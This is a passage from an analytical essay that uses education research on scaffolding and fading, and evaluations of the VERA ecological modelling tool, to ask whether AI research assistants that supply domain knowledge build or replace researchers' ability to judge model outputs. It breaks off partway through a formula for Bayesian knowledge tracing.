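# Scaffolded scientific modelling as a template for AI research assistants that supply domain knowledge

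## Scaffolding, conceptual models and the question for AI research tools

Scaffolding, in education research, means temporary support for a task that a learner cannot yet do alone but eventually should. The word comes from studies of adults helping small children with a puzzle, and researchers have since applied it to question prompts, lesson plans and software. Some of that software teaches science by having novices build and test models of a natural system and supplying facts they lack. AI research assistants now supply similar kinds of facts to working researchers. The education research might therefore help predict whether this supplied knowledge builds a researcher's ability to judge a model's output or substitutes for that ability.

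Suppose a student has to explain why barn owls are disappearing from a farming district, but she does not know what barn owls eat. She can still think of possible causes, such as hard winters or busier roads. She will not think of the mowing of rough grassland, because mowing affects the owls through voles, their main food.

Her task starts with a *conceptual model*, a diagram or description of a system's parts and how they affect one another. Hers has a box for owls, a box for cars and an arrow between them. To add a box for voles, she would need *domain knowledge*, the facts and relationships specific to a field, such as what a species eats or how long it lives.

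A conceptual model becomes a simulation once every arrow has a number or a rule, so that a computer can work out what happens next. A very crude simulation of the owls needs only two numbers: *b*, the number of young per owl that survive to join the population each year, and *d*, the share of owls that die each year. *N* owls this year become *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*) next year, so the population holds steady if *b* and *d* are both 0.5. The student blames the cars and raises *d* to 0.6, and 100 owls become 90 after one year and 81 after two. If that matches the district's counts, she may well stop investigating.

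But leaving *d* at 0.5 and lowering *b* to 0.4 gives the same curve, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two. The roads are then harmless, and the owls are short of voles. Rerunning the simulation can't distinguish the two explanations, but someone who knows owls can, by asking how many young each pair is raising. Hunger shrinks the broods, while traffic mostly doesn't affect the broods of surviving pairs. This is a small example of the *capacity to judge outputs*, which means being able to tell whether a model's or an assistant's result is right, why it is wrong if it is, and how far to rely on it.

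Software can supply what is missing from the student's drawing. VERA, a modelling tool that provides ecological knowledge, does this for people in roughly her position. Once she has the voles, her model will probably improve immediately, which is a gain in *assisted performance* (how well she does with the support). That gain doesn't guarantee better *unaided performance* (how well she does after the support is removed).

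### What makes support a scaffold

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, watched a tutor help 30 children aged three to five fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor left as much as possible to the child, tried verbal instruction before physically helping, and decided what to do next based on whether the child had just succeeded or failed. They called this scaffolding, a process that lets a child or novice reach a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". They hoped the child would not only finish the pyramid but also become more competent.

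Researchers now identify scaffolding by three features from the later literature: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010) settled on these after reviewing a decade of studies in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*. Contingency means that the support fits the learner's current state, so the helper has to keep checking it. Fading is the gradual removal of support as the learner becomes able to do without it. Transfer of responsibility means that the learner ends up in charge of the task, including the decisions the helper used to make.

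*Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces a list of six tutor functions that the psychologist Barbara Rogoff drew from the 1976 paper. The tutor got the child interested, cut the problem down to manageable steps, kept the child working toward the goal, pointed out where an attempt fell short of the ideal, limited frustration and demonstrated a polished version of the act. None of these involved telling the child a fact about the world, and everything there was to know about the pyramid was in the blocks on the table.

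The owl student's case differs because no amount of encouragement or simplification will teach her that owls eat voles. Supplying that fact could still count as scaffolding, since Wood and colleagues described the tutor as taking charge of whatever was beyond the learner's reach so that the learner could concentrate on the rest. But this reading stretches the original idea, and researchers have not agreed on it. *Scaffolding*, a survey chapter, lists among the current debates whether scaffolding has to contain domain-specific knowledge and whether it has to fade.

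The experimental support for the metaphor is weaker than its fame suggests. The 1976 paper was descriptive. The experiment that made the idea canonical was Wood, Wood and Middleton's (1978) *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, in which 32 children were taught the block puzzle by four methods, eight children to each. Children whose tutor helped contingently, giving more help after a failure and less after a success, did between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations better than the rest. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, reasonably calls effects of that size implausible. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Their tutors followed the prescribed instruction about as closely as the original tutors had (68.9% against 70%), but contingent help made no difference to how well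 the children later did on their own.

Nienke Smit, who led the replication, told Utrecht University that it does not show that scaffolding never works, and suggested to Hendrick that three-year-olds may struggle to keep their attention on a shared task. Both points seem fair. A null result with toddlers and blocks is weak evidence about adults using simulations. Still, nobody can now cite the 1978 result as proof that well-fitted help improves what learners can later do alone, and separate evidence is needed on whether withdrawing support builds independence in older learners.

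### Support that nobody plans to remove

By the early 2000s, "scaffolding" had come to mean almost any kind of help. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, complained that under such a loose definition, stairs, chairs and aeroplanes would all be scaffolds. Each lets people do what they could not do otherwise, but they aren't expected to learn to do it unaided.

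His remedy was to make fading part of the definition of scaffolding. He treated support that stays as part of distributed intelligence, in which the person, the artefacts and the surroundings accomplish the activity together and no single mind possesses the skill. A *permanent tool* in this sense is support that nobody means to withdraw, so competence belongs to the person and the tool together. The same program can be a scaffold in a classroom and a permanent tool in a laboratory, depending on whether anyone ever takes it away and on what the user can do afterwards.

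Pea commented on four articles about software for learning science and found no data on fading in any of them. He suspected that many of the software's features helped students do good work only while they were using them. One of the programs, Galapagos Finches, lets students investigate changing plant and animal populations, and its templates offer two ways of comparing the data: over time, or across groups such as males and females. A student who picks from those options will produce something that looks like a biologist's analysis, but this doesn't show that she would think to make the comparison without the template. Pea brought up Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues. The same doubt applies to the owl student if a program has supplied the voles for her. Pea argued that researchers should have to show that the learner could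 not have done the task alone, and then work out what fading is needed for the ability to last.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) had earlier drawn a related distinction in *Partners in Cognition*, between effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, and effects *of* it, which show up later when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the first kind with a pianist who keeps better rhythm while the metronome ticks. An effect *of* the metronome would be better rhythm once it is off.

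The two effects can go in opposite directions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* cites satellite navigation, which gets people to their destination while their own sense of direction gets worse. Maps and Arabic numerals have a better lasting effect, since people can internalize them and think with them afterwards. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement in the partnership. If so, the same tool could have quite different lasting effects on two people, which a study that reports only on the tool will miss.

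### What has to stay in the head

In *Person-plus*, a chapter in a 1993 volume on distributed cognition, Perkins considers a student with an excellent notebook on medieval history. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head (the "person-solo"). Perkins proposes to count the student and the notebook as one system, the "person-plus", which has learned whatever is in either. His equivalent access hypothesis holds that what matters is the kind of knowledge, how it is represented and how readily the system can retrieve and use it, and that its location does not matter in itself. An engineer designing a bridge works this way, relying on strength tables, building regulations and design software for much of the knowledge and some of the reasoning.

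He makes an exception for "higher-order knowledge", meaning a field's strategies for solving problems and its patterns of justification, explanation and inquiry, which he thinks should mostly stay in the person. He gives four reasons. People use this knowledge almost continuously during complex work, unlike a formula they look up once a month. It changes slowly, so it is worth memorising. There is little of it compared with a field's facts. And people need it when no particular storage system is available, such as in meetings or while mowing the lawn.

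The division looks attractive in the owl example. A database can supply the facts about the vole diet, while the student should know that a curve that matches the data is not yet an explanation, and that the next step is to find a measurement for which the rival models predict different results. An AI assistant that supplied the facts and left the reasoning to her would seem harmless, or even helpful.

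The division is less clean than it looks, though. "Find a measurement on which the models disagree" is higher-order knowledge, but turning it into a test took a fact about owls, that hungry pairs raise fewer young. A student who knew the maxim but no facts would not know what to ask the database for. Perkins himself gives part of the reason when he rejects what he calls the "fingertip effect", the assumption that people will use a resource well just because it is within reach. Students given word processors, for instance, mostly fixed spelling and small points of style and hardly changed the structure of their writing. Experienced writers did restructure, but they had already been doing so by hand.

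His second worry is about decisions. People often do well to rely on their surroundings for decisions, as when they follow the instructions for assembling a stereo. Learners usually give up decisions at first and gradually get them back. He argues that in much of schooling they never do, because teachers choose nearly all the problems. When the assignments stop, former students fail to notice problems worth solving. A research assistant that always proposes which variable to add next could have a similar effect, even if it never supplied a wrong fact.

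### Why test anyone without their tools?

Researchers usually keep their tools. A working ecologist will still have her database and AI assistant next year, so a test that takes them away measures how she would perform in a situation she is unlikely to face. Pea himself raises this objection, asking "Why fade?" if people can count on regular access to the support. Nobody asks adult scientists to do without statistical software or visualisations, and he calls fading a "somewhat Puritanical concept". He advises weighing the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to manage without it.

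Insisting on unaided work also has a drawback. Pea (1993), in *Practices of distributed intelligence and designs for education*, describes a trade-off between access and understanding. Tools let more people work on complex, worthwhile problems, perhaps with a shallower grasp of the foundations. Requiring the foundations first may deepen understanding, but it shuts many people out of the whole problem. Without the information about voles, the owl student is stuck rather than learning better.

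Salomon and colleagues anticipated the objection. They granted that once intelligent tools were everywhere, the question of what residue they leave "might be moot", but answered that the tools were not yet common enough and that new dilemmas would still call for "an independent and capable thinking mind". Intelligent tools are plainly common now, but the second reason still holds, more specifically because someone has to judge the tool. Constant access to the assistant doesn't help with this, because an assistant that is wrong about the owls is quite likely to be wrong again when the researcher asks it to check. She needs *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. She can't do that if everything she knows about the matter came from the advice.

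This reply is good, but it does not hold for every tool. Pea describes a forest ranger who estimates timber from the diameters of trees. With an ordinary tape, she measures a circumference of 6 feet, remembers to divide by pi, and calculates a diameter of 1.9 feet, with a chance of error at every step. With a tape rescaled to show diameter, she wraps it round the trunk and reads off 1.9 directly. A ranger who has never heard of pi can use this tape just as well, and will probably do better than one who does the calculation. Somebody did have to judge the tape, but its maker could do that once for every tree. The ranger only needs to know that the tape is for trunks, not planks.

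So the reply fails when a single check can cover all later uses. It also fails when an easy, independent test will catch a bad result whether or not the user understands the subject, or when the user's judgement is so much worse than the tool's that her corrections would do more harm than good. It holds when errors differ from case to case, look just like correct answers, and nothing else checks them before somebody acts on them. The two owl models are cases like this. A good deal of research probably is too, though how much is an empirical question, and the range of cases where the reply holds will change as assistants become more reliable and automatic checking spreads.

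The objection has a point about the choice of test. An ecologist who can't reconstruct food webs from memory might still notice that nobody has looked at the broods. If judgement is what matters, it makes sense to show her some wrong results and give her access to the library, the statistics package and her colleagues, but not to the assistant whose output is in question.

### The argument from scaffolding to AI assistants

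An optimist can take scaffolded modelling as a template and argue that AI assistants which supply domain knowledge will make researchers better judges of models. A *general-purpose AI assistant* here is a system, such as a chatbot or agent, that can answer, explain or complete almost any task and that nobody built to teach one skill. The argument needs five premises:

1. Supplying novices with domain knowledge improves the models they build.
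2. Their competence remains when the support is withdrawn.
3. What they learn includes the knowledge that the tool supplied.
4. That learning includes the capacity to judge outputs.
5. An AI assistant resembles the scaffold in the respects that matter.

The first premise concerns only assisted performance, and it is the easiest to believe. A student who is told about the voles will draw a better diagram. Combined with only the resemblance claimed at the end of the list, this premise would show that AI assistants improve the work people do with them. Hardly anyone disputes that, and it gives no reason to expect people to become better judges.

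Lasting competence is a stronger claim, and it can be true even if the student learned none of the facts the tool supplied. After a term of building simulations, she may be much better at building them because she practised, yet still not know what a barn owl eats. The supplied facts would then have kept the exercise going without teaching her any ecology. The argument therefore needs a separate claim that she learned those facts, which has to be checked by testing her on them after the tool is gone.

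A learner might remember that owls eat voles and still accept the wrong model because she does not notice that a curve fits two explanations equally well. The inference from knowledge to judgement looks like the weakest of those about learners. Better diagrams and higher marks on a quiz about owls do not establish it. Researchers could test it by giving people flawed results and seeing whether they catch the flaws.

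Researchers need some competence that would survive the removal of an AI assistant, because their ability to judge the assistant must be at least partly independent of it. This holds even if nobody ever removes the assistant outside an experiment. Dropping the premise about withdrawal, on the grounds that fading is pointless for working researchers, would therefore not remove the requirement.

Unlike the rest of the argument, the resemblance between assistant and scaffold is used to apply findings about one kind of system to another. On Pea's definition, a scaffold must fade, so an assistant that answers every question as fully on the thousandth day as on the first is not a scaffold. The assistant may also build the whole model instead of just supplying the voles, whereas the tutor with the wooden blocks took care not to do the whole task. If the resemblance fails, AI assistants might still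 build judgement, but the classroom results would no longer be a reason to expect it.

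## VERA, a modelling tool that supplies ecological knowledge

VERA, the Virtual Experimentation Research Assistant, is a free web application in which people draw a conceptual model of an ecosystem and run it as a simulation. The Design Intelligence Lab at Georgia Tech develops it for biology, ecology and computer science students and for citizen scientists. VERA is a good test case for the premise that supplying novices with domain knowledge improves their models, because its developers make almost the same claim. An, Bates and colleagues (2019) reported in *Cognitive Assistance for Inquiry-Based Modeling* that access to the Encyclopedia of Life, the Smithsonian Institution's online database of species, helped students build more complex models. The evidence for this claim is thin, although the system itself is carefully engineered.

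### From a diagram to a simulation

A VERA user draws boxes and arrows on a canvas. The notation has the unwieldy name of component-mechanism-phenomenon language. Components are the boxes, which stand for living populations such as sheep or for non-living things such as sunlight. Mechanisms are the arrows, which show how one component acts on another. The phenomenon is whatever the user is trying to explain, such as the disappearance of the barn owls. VERA permits five kinds of arrow:

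- *X consumes Y*: X eats some or all of Y and gains carbon from it.
- *X destroys Y*: X damages or kills Y but gains no carbon.
- *X produces Y*: X creates Y at some rate.
- *X becomes Y on death*: Y appears when X dies.
- *X affects Y*: X raises or lowers Y's growth in a way that the other relations don't cover.

The student modelling owls would draw "owl consumes vole" and perhaps "car destroys owl". The simulation needs to distinguish "consumes" from "destroys" because an owl gains energy from eating a vole, while a car gains nothing from killing an owl.

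The boxes and arrows also have numerical parameters. A living population has thirteen, such as lifespan and body mass, and an arrow has up to two, such as the probability that a predator within range of its prey will eat it. *Learning Ecology with VERA Using Conceptual Models and Simulations* (Rugaber, Bunin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of wolves, sheep and grass as its running example. The model starts with 200 wolves, which live for 180 months and can have five young every 12 months from age 30 months.

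When the user runs the model, a compiler translates it into a program for NetLogo, a widely used simulation system, so the user doesn't have to write any code. NetLogo runs an agent-based simulation, which tracks individual animals instead of applying one formula to the whole population, as *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*) did for the owls. Births and deaths follow from what happens to each animal. VERA scatters the wolves and sheep over a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each simulated month, if a wolf has a sheep within range, the program draws a random number. If the number is below the interaction probability, the wolf takes a share of the sheep's carbon biomass, and a sheep with no biomass left disappears. Animals also move, burn energy, breed and die of old age. VERA plots the populations over time, and the user can then change something and run the model again.

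The curves still need interpreting. In one set of results that Rugaber and colleagues print, the grass falls from 1,000 units to 57 in the first month. The wolves stay at 200 for two months and then drop to 85 in the third, with 733 sheep still on the grid. This might reflect something about wolves, or it might be an artefact of a tiny world in which an animal that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. An, Rugaber and colleagues (2022) write in *Contextualizing Large-Scale Domain Knowledge for Conceptual Modeling and Simulation* that they want learners to change variables and see for themselves what happens, and that accurate scientific prediction is not VERA's core aim.

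A later check gives some support to that more modest purpose. In *Using Analytics on Student Created Data to Content Validate Pedagogical Tools*, Kos, Eaton and colleagues (2023) collected 971 population curves from 263 models built by about 60 students and independent users. They used two automatic methods to sort the curves into patterns such as exponential growth, oscillation and dying off. The two methods agreed on 89.38% of the test set, and fewer than 5% of all the curves fitted none of the patterns. So VERA mostly produces curves that a biology student would recognise from a textbook. The check didn't test whether the particular species in a model would really behave that way. The most common pattern, at 43%, was a population dying off, which may have more to do with the settings novices chose than with how real populations behave.

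### What the encyclopedia supplies

VERA's "Lookup EOL" feature saves the owl student from finding every parameter herself, a task that might keep her from ever running a simulation. She types a common or scientific name and picks the right species from a list. VERA then retrieves the encyclopedia's records for that species and fills in the parameters, which she can change.

The encyclopedia covers almost two million species and has about eleven million records of their traits. Most of its data on barn owls would be useless in a population simulation, so An and colleagues matched nine of the thirteen parameters to particular kinds of record. For instance, the parameter for reproductive maturity uses records of "age at first birth", "onset of fertility" and "egg laying begins". If a species has several lifespan records, VERA takes the average. If a record is missing, VERA tries to estimate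 the value from the species' body mass and its place in the family tree. It sets a mammal's carbon biomass at 0.16 times its body mass and a freshwater reptile's at 0.122 times. If no such rule applies, it uses 0.1.

The researchers also reduced the types of interaction that the model's arrows can represent. Global Biotic Interactions, an open database of how species interact, distinguishes 22 types, which they cut down to VERA's short list. "Eat" and "preys on" became "consumes", while "kill" and "get infected by" became "destroys". Pollination became "produces", which is a rough fit. This loses a lot of biology but keeps what the simulation needs, mainly whether one population gains when another loses.

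The lookup supplies numbers only for a species that the user has already named, so the owl student can find out how long a vole lives only after she has thought of voles. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) lists knowledge of specific interactions between species among the things the encyclopedia provides to VERA. But in a later account of the lookup, *Contextualized Access to Large-Scale Domain Knowledge for Conceptual Modeling of Agent-Based Systems*, An, Hammock and colleagues list feeding relationships among the kinds of knowledge that future work should add. The student could still read the encyclopedia's page on barn owls, where she would presumably come across voles. VERA's lookup therefore fills in parameters, while a student who searches the encyclopedia herself may find a component that her model is missing.

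The numbers can also be wrong. Duncan Hughes, an instructor at North Georgia Technical College, described one case to AI-ALOE, a US research institute for adult learning that supports VERA. When he and his colleagues set up the brook trout, they noticed that the brown trout had the same life history and ecological information, and they then found enough in the encyclopedia to tell the two species apart. An instructor in environmental technology can be expected to notice this, but a student who needs the lookup probably can't. In the running example with the wolves, a domestic sheep has a body mass of 19.66 kg, less than half that of most adult sheep, and a student unfamiliar with sheep might well leave the value unchanged.

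### The sheep, grass and wolf exercise

In autumn 2018, An and colleagues introduced VERA to a general ecology course at a large American university. The students had just covered energy flow and food webs. They had a 20-minute tutorial in one class period, and in the next they followed written instructions for a four-phase exercise.

In phase 1, the students use VERA's default parameters to simulate sheep that have nothing to eat, and the sheep die out. They then add grass, link it to the sheep with a "consumes" arrow and treat it as unlimited, and the sheep multiply without end. The instructions specify what goes into the model. The students have to describe and explain the curve, which isn't hard at this stage. One wrote that the sheep were gone after 20 months because there was no food.

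In phase 2, the grass becomes a resource that can run out, and both populations fall. The students then add sunlight, with an "affects" arrow pointing to the grass, and the grass grows back. VERA supplies the rules for how light speeds up growth. The students have to work out that sunlight now limits the sheep, although no arrow joins the two. Mowing affects barn owls in the same indirect way.

Students first use the encyclopedia in phase 3, when they replace the sheep's default breeding values with recorded values for lifespan, reproductive maturity and number of offspring. The sheep population then grows in steps instead of exploding. VERA and the encyclopedia supply the realistic numbers, but the students must explain why those numbers slow the growth, which requires understanding what each parameter does.

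Phase 4 adds wolves, again with values from the encyclopedia. One student wrote that the sheep declined only slightly while the wolf population became quite large, and another wrote that the sheep steadily fell to a very low count. An and colleagues give both observations without comment. The two students may have used different settings, or the simulation's random numbers may have differed. A student who saw only one of these outcomes would have no reason to wonder whether it came from the settings or from chance.

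An optional final question asked students to find their own way to control the sheep and encouraged them to search the encyclopedia for species. Some students added humans as predators, and others added goats and cows as competitors.

Before that question, the instructions specified which species to include and how to connect them. Nearly everyone already knows that sheep eat grass and wolves eat sheep. The exercise could teach students how populations respond to changes in breeding or food, but it left almost no room for the encyclopedia to supply anything like the voles.

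This seems typical of how VERA has worked best. Rugaber and colleagues acknowledge that experimental success "has been limited to implementations where the instructor has carefully crafted" most of the parameters and pointed students to one or a few of them. They add that students who learn this way can't create their own ecological systems without starting from an instructor's design or a built-in example.

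### What students learned in the 2018 studies

Of the 91 students enrolled in the ecology course, 52 took the same test before and after the exercise. An and colleagues estimated the gain in biology at 0.46, which appears to mean about half a question per student (p = 0.03). They found no reliable change on questions about why scientists use conceptual models and simulations (p = 0.50).

The gain of half a question could easily have other causes. The students were answering the same questions for the second time, and no comparison group took both tests without using VERA. Simulating sheep may plausibly have taught them something about populations, but the study doesn't establish this, and it can't separate the effect of the encyclopedia from the effect of the exercise. The students' reflections were mostly positive, but most found the parameters difficult, and one admitted to not really understanding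 how to manipulate them. Filling in a value automatically saves a student from searching for it, but may not help her understand what it means.

The laboratory study, run in the same term, was smaller and more controlled. Fifteen volunteers from an introductory biology course spent two hours on the same tutorial, exercise and tests, and then worked on an open question about why the sheep population was shrinking. Fourteen of them took both tests. Their average score rose from 71.6 to 83.3 in biology but fell from 73.2 to 66.1 in modelling.

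The fall in the modelling score is weak evidence that VERA made anyone worse at modelling. The 14 students answered four modelling questions each time, giving 56 answers, and the two averages correspond to 41 correct answers before and 37 after. The result does show that students who improved at biology did not also improve at modelling. When Rugaber and colleagues cited the ecology course in 2025 as evidence for VERA, they gave the biology result and left out the modelling one.

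An and colleagues suggest that students saw conceptual models and simulations as "ground truths" rather than as abstractions for explaining and predicting the world. When asked why scientists might use simulation models, the most popular wrong answer was "because they determine the exact outcome of an ecological scenario with set inputs". The students also didn't improve on a question about what the simulator would generate if they ran the same simulation several times. VERA's simulations use random numbers, so repeated runs can differ.

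Two different mistakes could explain that popular answer. A student might think that the same inputs always give the same output, which is false for VERA but true of much other software. Or she might think that the output is what would happen in a real field. The second mistake is much more serious for anyone who has to judge a model, but a multiple-choice answer doesn't show which mistake a student made. An and colleagues also acknowledge that the students may have learned nothing about modelling, that the questions may have been inadequate, or that a test before and after may be the wrong way to measure modelling skill. Their "ground truths" reading is therefore a conjecture from a handful of answers, but it is worrying because these students had just spent up to two hours changing a simulation's settings and watching its results change.

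Both studies tested students in the same session as the exercise, so neither shows whether even the biology gain lasted beyond that session.

### Did the encyclopedia improve the models?

The claim about more complex models comes from the open question in the laboratory study. An and colleagues scored each student's most complex model by counting its components and relationships. Scores ranged from 3, for two components and one relationship, to 12. They also asked students how often they had used the encyclopedia while building their models. Three said always, six most of the time, four about half the time and two sometimes. Students who reported using it more tended to propose more hypotheses (a correlation of 0.38) and build more complex models (0.26).

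A correlation of 0.26 means reported use accounts for about 7% of the variation in complexity. With 15 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.68, so these data are compatible with heavier users building simpler models. The interval for the correlation with the number of hypotheses also includes zero.

Even a strong correlation would not show that using the encyclopedia led students to build more complex models. A student with six species in a model has more to look up than one with two, and a keen student might both read more and draw more. Every student had access to the encyclopedia and nobody reported never using it, so there was no comparison group without it. An and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that providing access helped students build more complex models, though they say in their conclusion that a comparison with and without the scaffolding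 is still needed.

One student's explanation is better evidence than the correlations. This student modelled parasites and infection because the encyclopedia's page on sheep mentioned diseases, so a supplied fact led to a new box in the model, as the voles would for the owl student. Others may have done the same, since ten of the 15 said they had used the encyclopedia to find predators. Twelve had used it to find parameter values.

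Complexity is also a doubtful measure of quality. One participant scored 9 with hypotheses about bears, wolves, and bears and wolves together. The owl student could get a much higher score by adding foxes, cats and buzzards to her diagram without finding the voles.

Later work on VERA only partly fills the gap. *Scientific Modeling Using Large Scale Knowledge* (2020) reports on a study with college students and repeats the claim that access to the encyclopedia led to more complex models and more hypotheses, but its abstract mentions no comparison group.

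An and colleagues compared models that the same users built with and without the lookup. They picked 26 people who had used VERA on their own between 2018 and 2021 and had built models both ways. These users had made 79 models from scratch. After adjusting for how many models a user had already built, the researchers found that models made with the lookup had about 0.76 more living components and about 3.6 more components and relationships in total. These models were also much more likely to have parameters that differed from the defaults.

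Choosing people who had worked both ways was a good idea because it avoids simply comparing keen users with casual ones. But the users decided when to use the lookup. A model counted as a lookup model only if more than one of its components came from the lookup, so larger models had more chances to qualify. The result about parameters is nearly automatic, since the lookup is meant to replace defaults. The two sets of models also sometimes differed in subject. In the models without the lookup, 13 of the 60 living components had names such as "GPUs" and "Casual Bicycle Riders", which an encyclopedia of species can't help with, compared with only 3 of 47 in the lookup models. An and colleagues call the study correlational and ask for a controlled experiment. They had no data on what anyone learned.

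How people use VERA may matter more than whether they use the lookup. In *Understanding Self-Directed Learning in an Online Laboratory*, An, Rugaber and colleagues (2022) examined 822 models by 315 independent users. After dropping a few outliers, they sorted the rest by the user's behaviour. In 382 cases the user mainly ran simulations, often of a copied example, and in 338 the user mainly drew the model. Only 69 models came from the full cycle of building, simulating and revising. These were the most complex, with an average complexity score of 12.5, compared with 8.5 for the mainly simulated models and 6.2 for the mainly drawn ones. This too is a correlation, and people who set out to build a big model have more reason to keep revising it. Still, most of these models never went through the full cycle, on which VERA's educational case depends.

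The study closest to a controlled trial, *Effects of Guidance on Learning about Ill-defined Problems* (An, Weigel and Goel, 2022), varied the instructions but not the encyclopedia. It assigned six laboratory sections of a biology class to one of two conditions, and 79 students took part. The guided students got a predator–prey problem and advice on solving it, chiefly by reducing the number of predators. The others chose their own problem and had little guidance. Both groups then received the same new task of adjusting a model of ospreys and the fish they eat so that both species survived longer.

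The guided students did not do clearly better, averaging 0.91 out of 1 against 0.84. They mostly adjusted existing parameters, especially the predator's, as the earlier advice had suggested. Some of the less guided students also added new species and relationships, and An and colleagues report that this group's models were significantly more complex. The size of that difference is unclear, because the published figures can't all be right. The averages are 8.0 and 7.1, but both medians are 5, which puts each mean more than one standard deviation from its median, and that is mathematically impossible. A median of 5 would also mean that the typical student in either group added nothing, since the starting model already scored 5. The experiment still suggests that help with one problem can narrow what people try on the next.

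Supplying facts probably improves a novice's model at least sometimes, and the student who read about sheep diseases is a believable example of how it can. But VERA's evaluations did not include a group of students who tackled the same problem without the encyclopedia. The premise that supplied knowledge improves models is therefore plausible mostly for reasons that were available before the studies.

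### Support that accumulates

The developers describe VERA's help as cognitive scaffolding, but none of their papers describes a plan to withdraw it. The lookup fills in species parameters in the same way however often someone has used it. Pea's test for scaffolding requires the help to fade, so by that test VERA may be a permanent tool. A teacher could still withdraw the help gradually, for example by having students estimate the parameters themselves after a few weeks.

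Most of VERA's development has added support for users. They can copy and modify four ready-made models: exponential growth, logistic growth (which levels off as resources run short), predator and prey, and competition for the same resource. A conversational agent, AskJill, answers questions about how to use the software. *Question Answering with Encyclopedia of Life* describes another tool within VERA, which uses the encyclopedia to answer questions. Rugaber and colleagues are also developing automatic coaches that would encourage users who only draw models to work in a more exploratory way. These coaches would be closer to scaffolding in the original sense, because their help would depend on what the learner had been doing.

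*Scaffolding Learners’ Ecological Domain Knowledge to Support Inquiry Based Modeling*, a more recent paper on VERA, again addresses learners who struggle because they lack domain knowledge or don't know where to find it. VERA remains in use, and AI-ALOE's *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) lists it among the eight technologies that the institute provides to adult learners.

Other modelling tools divide the work between learner and software differently. In Betty's Brain, a tool for middle school students, the learner teaches a virtual character called Betty by drawing a map of causes and effects. The learner can then ask what happens to one variable when another changes. The student therefore provides the ecological knowledge that VERA would supply. Co-Lab, for groups of early learners, provides ready-made relations and mathematical formulas to choose from and lets them compare their models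 with data. PROMETHEUS, for more advanced modellers, works with differential equations and recommends changes that would make a model fit the data better.

VERA had no similar help with revision when An and colleagues compared the three systems in 2019. Data can show a learner that her model is wrong even if she knows little ecology, whereas looking up a species can't. But data can't show which of two models is right when both fit equally well, as the two owl models did with the same counts.

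The latest addition to VERA uses a language model to edit diagrams. *T2MM* (Kos, Singh and Goel, 2026) describes a system that sends a user's typed request and current diagram to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. A request might be to add a bear and an owl and make the bear eat the owl. The language model returns a list of edits, and a program checks them against VERA's rules before applying them. The resulting diagram matched the intended one for 904 of 975 computer-generated requests. Accuracy was about 50% for requests that needed seven edits and below 4% for those that needed eight, though a stronger language model would probably do better.

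The check on the edits covers only what VERA's notation allows. It stops a user from making sunlight eat a sheep, because non-living things can't consume living ones, but it doesn't check whether bears eat owls. A student with a mistaken idea can therefore get a model that accurately represents it more quickly than before. Kos and colleagues hope the system will reduce the mental effort of building models and leave learners freer to investigate. They also think learners need to complete every step of scientific inquiry to benefit from it, and building the model is one of those steps. They have not yet tried the system with learners.

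## Fading: whether withdrawing support builds independence

VERA's developers have never withdrawn its support, so VERA provides no evidence about whether people stay competent without that support. Other researchers have removed prompts, hints and worked steps from science and mathematics lessons and then tested what students could do without them. Their results bear on two claims. The argument about AI assistants depends only on the first, that people who learned with support can still perform once it is gone. Advocates of fading make a stronger claim, that people perform better alone if support is reduced gradually than if they keep all of it until the last day.

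### Removing a solution one step at a time

A worked example, which is a problem printed with its solution, is the easiest kind of support to fade. *Does working memory moderate the effect of fading on math performance?* describes fading as removing the solution's steps in sequence until the learner solves the problem alone.

Suppose the owl student's teacher sets this problem. A district has 200 owls. Each year 0.3 young per owl join the population, and half of the owls die. How many are left after two years, and could different causes produce the same decline? The full solution has four steps:

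1. Work out the yearly growth factor: 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8.
2. Apply it to the first year: 200 × 0.8 = 160 owls.
3. Apply it to the second year: 160 × 0.8 = 128 owls.
4. Look for a rival explanation: 0.5 young per owl and a death rate of 0.7 would give the same counts, so find out how many young each pair is raising.

In backward fading, the student first studies a problem with all four steps filled in. The next problem has new numbers and leaves step 4 blank. The third leaves steps 3 and 4 blank, the fourth gives her only step 1, and the fifth gives her only the question. In forward fading, the teacher would blank out step 1 first and work downwards.

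The order affects what she practises. Over the five problems, backward fading gives her four attempts at finding a rival explanation and one at working out the growth factor, while forward fading reverses those numbers. Both sets end with the same unaided problem, but a student could finish the forward set with excellent arithmetic and almost no practice in looking for other explanations of a curve.

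Teachers can fade facts and feedback too. LearnLab's *Fading*, a reference page from a learning-science research centre, gives an example from Chinese vocabulary in which the student first sees a symbol with its English meaning, and later sees only the symbol and must supply the meaning. This example is the closest match to the knowledge VERA supplies. A version of VERA that used fading might fill in the vole's lifespan in the learner's first model and ask the learner for it in the third.

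### Deciding when the help goes

Under a fixed schedule, a teacher or designer decides in advance when to remove support, for instance by leaving one more step blank in each new problem. Nobody has to diagnose individual students, so the method takes little effort and works on paper. It suits a class only if the designer has correctly guessed how fast the students will learn and they learn at similar speeds. *Fading distributed scaffolds*, a study of paper science journals whose prompts and data tables became less structured over time, acknowledges that it is hard to decide when and how to fade support in materials that can't respond to the student.

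Software can instead withdraw support when the student's answers suggest that she is ready. Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson published in 1994. The program stores a probability *p* that the student has mastered a skill and updates it after every answer. It also needs the chance *s* that a student with the skill slips up and the chance *c* that a student without the skill gets the answer right anyway. After a correct answer, *p* becomes

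*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*)

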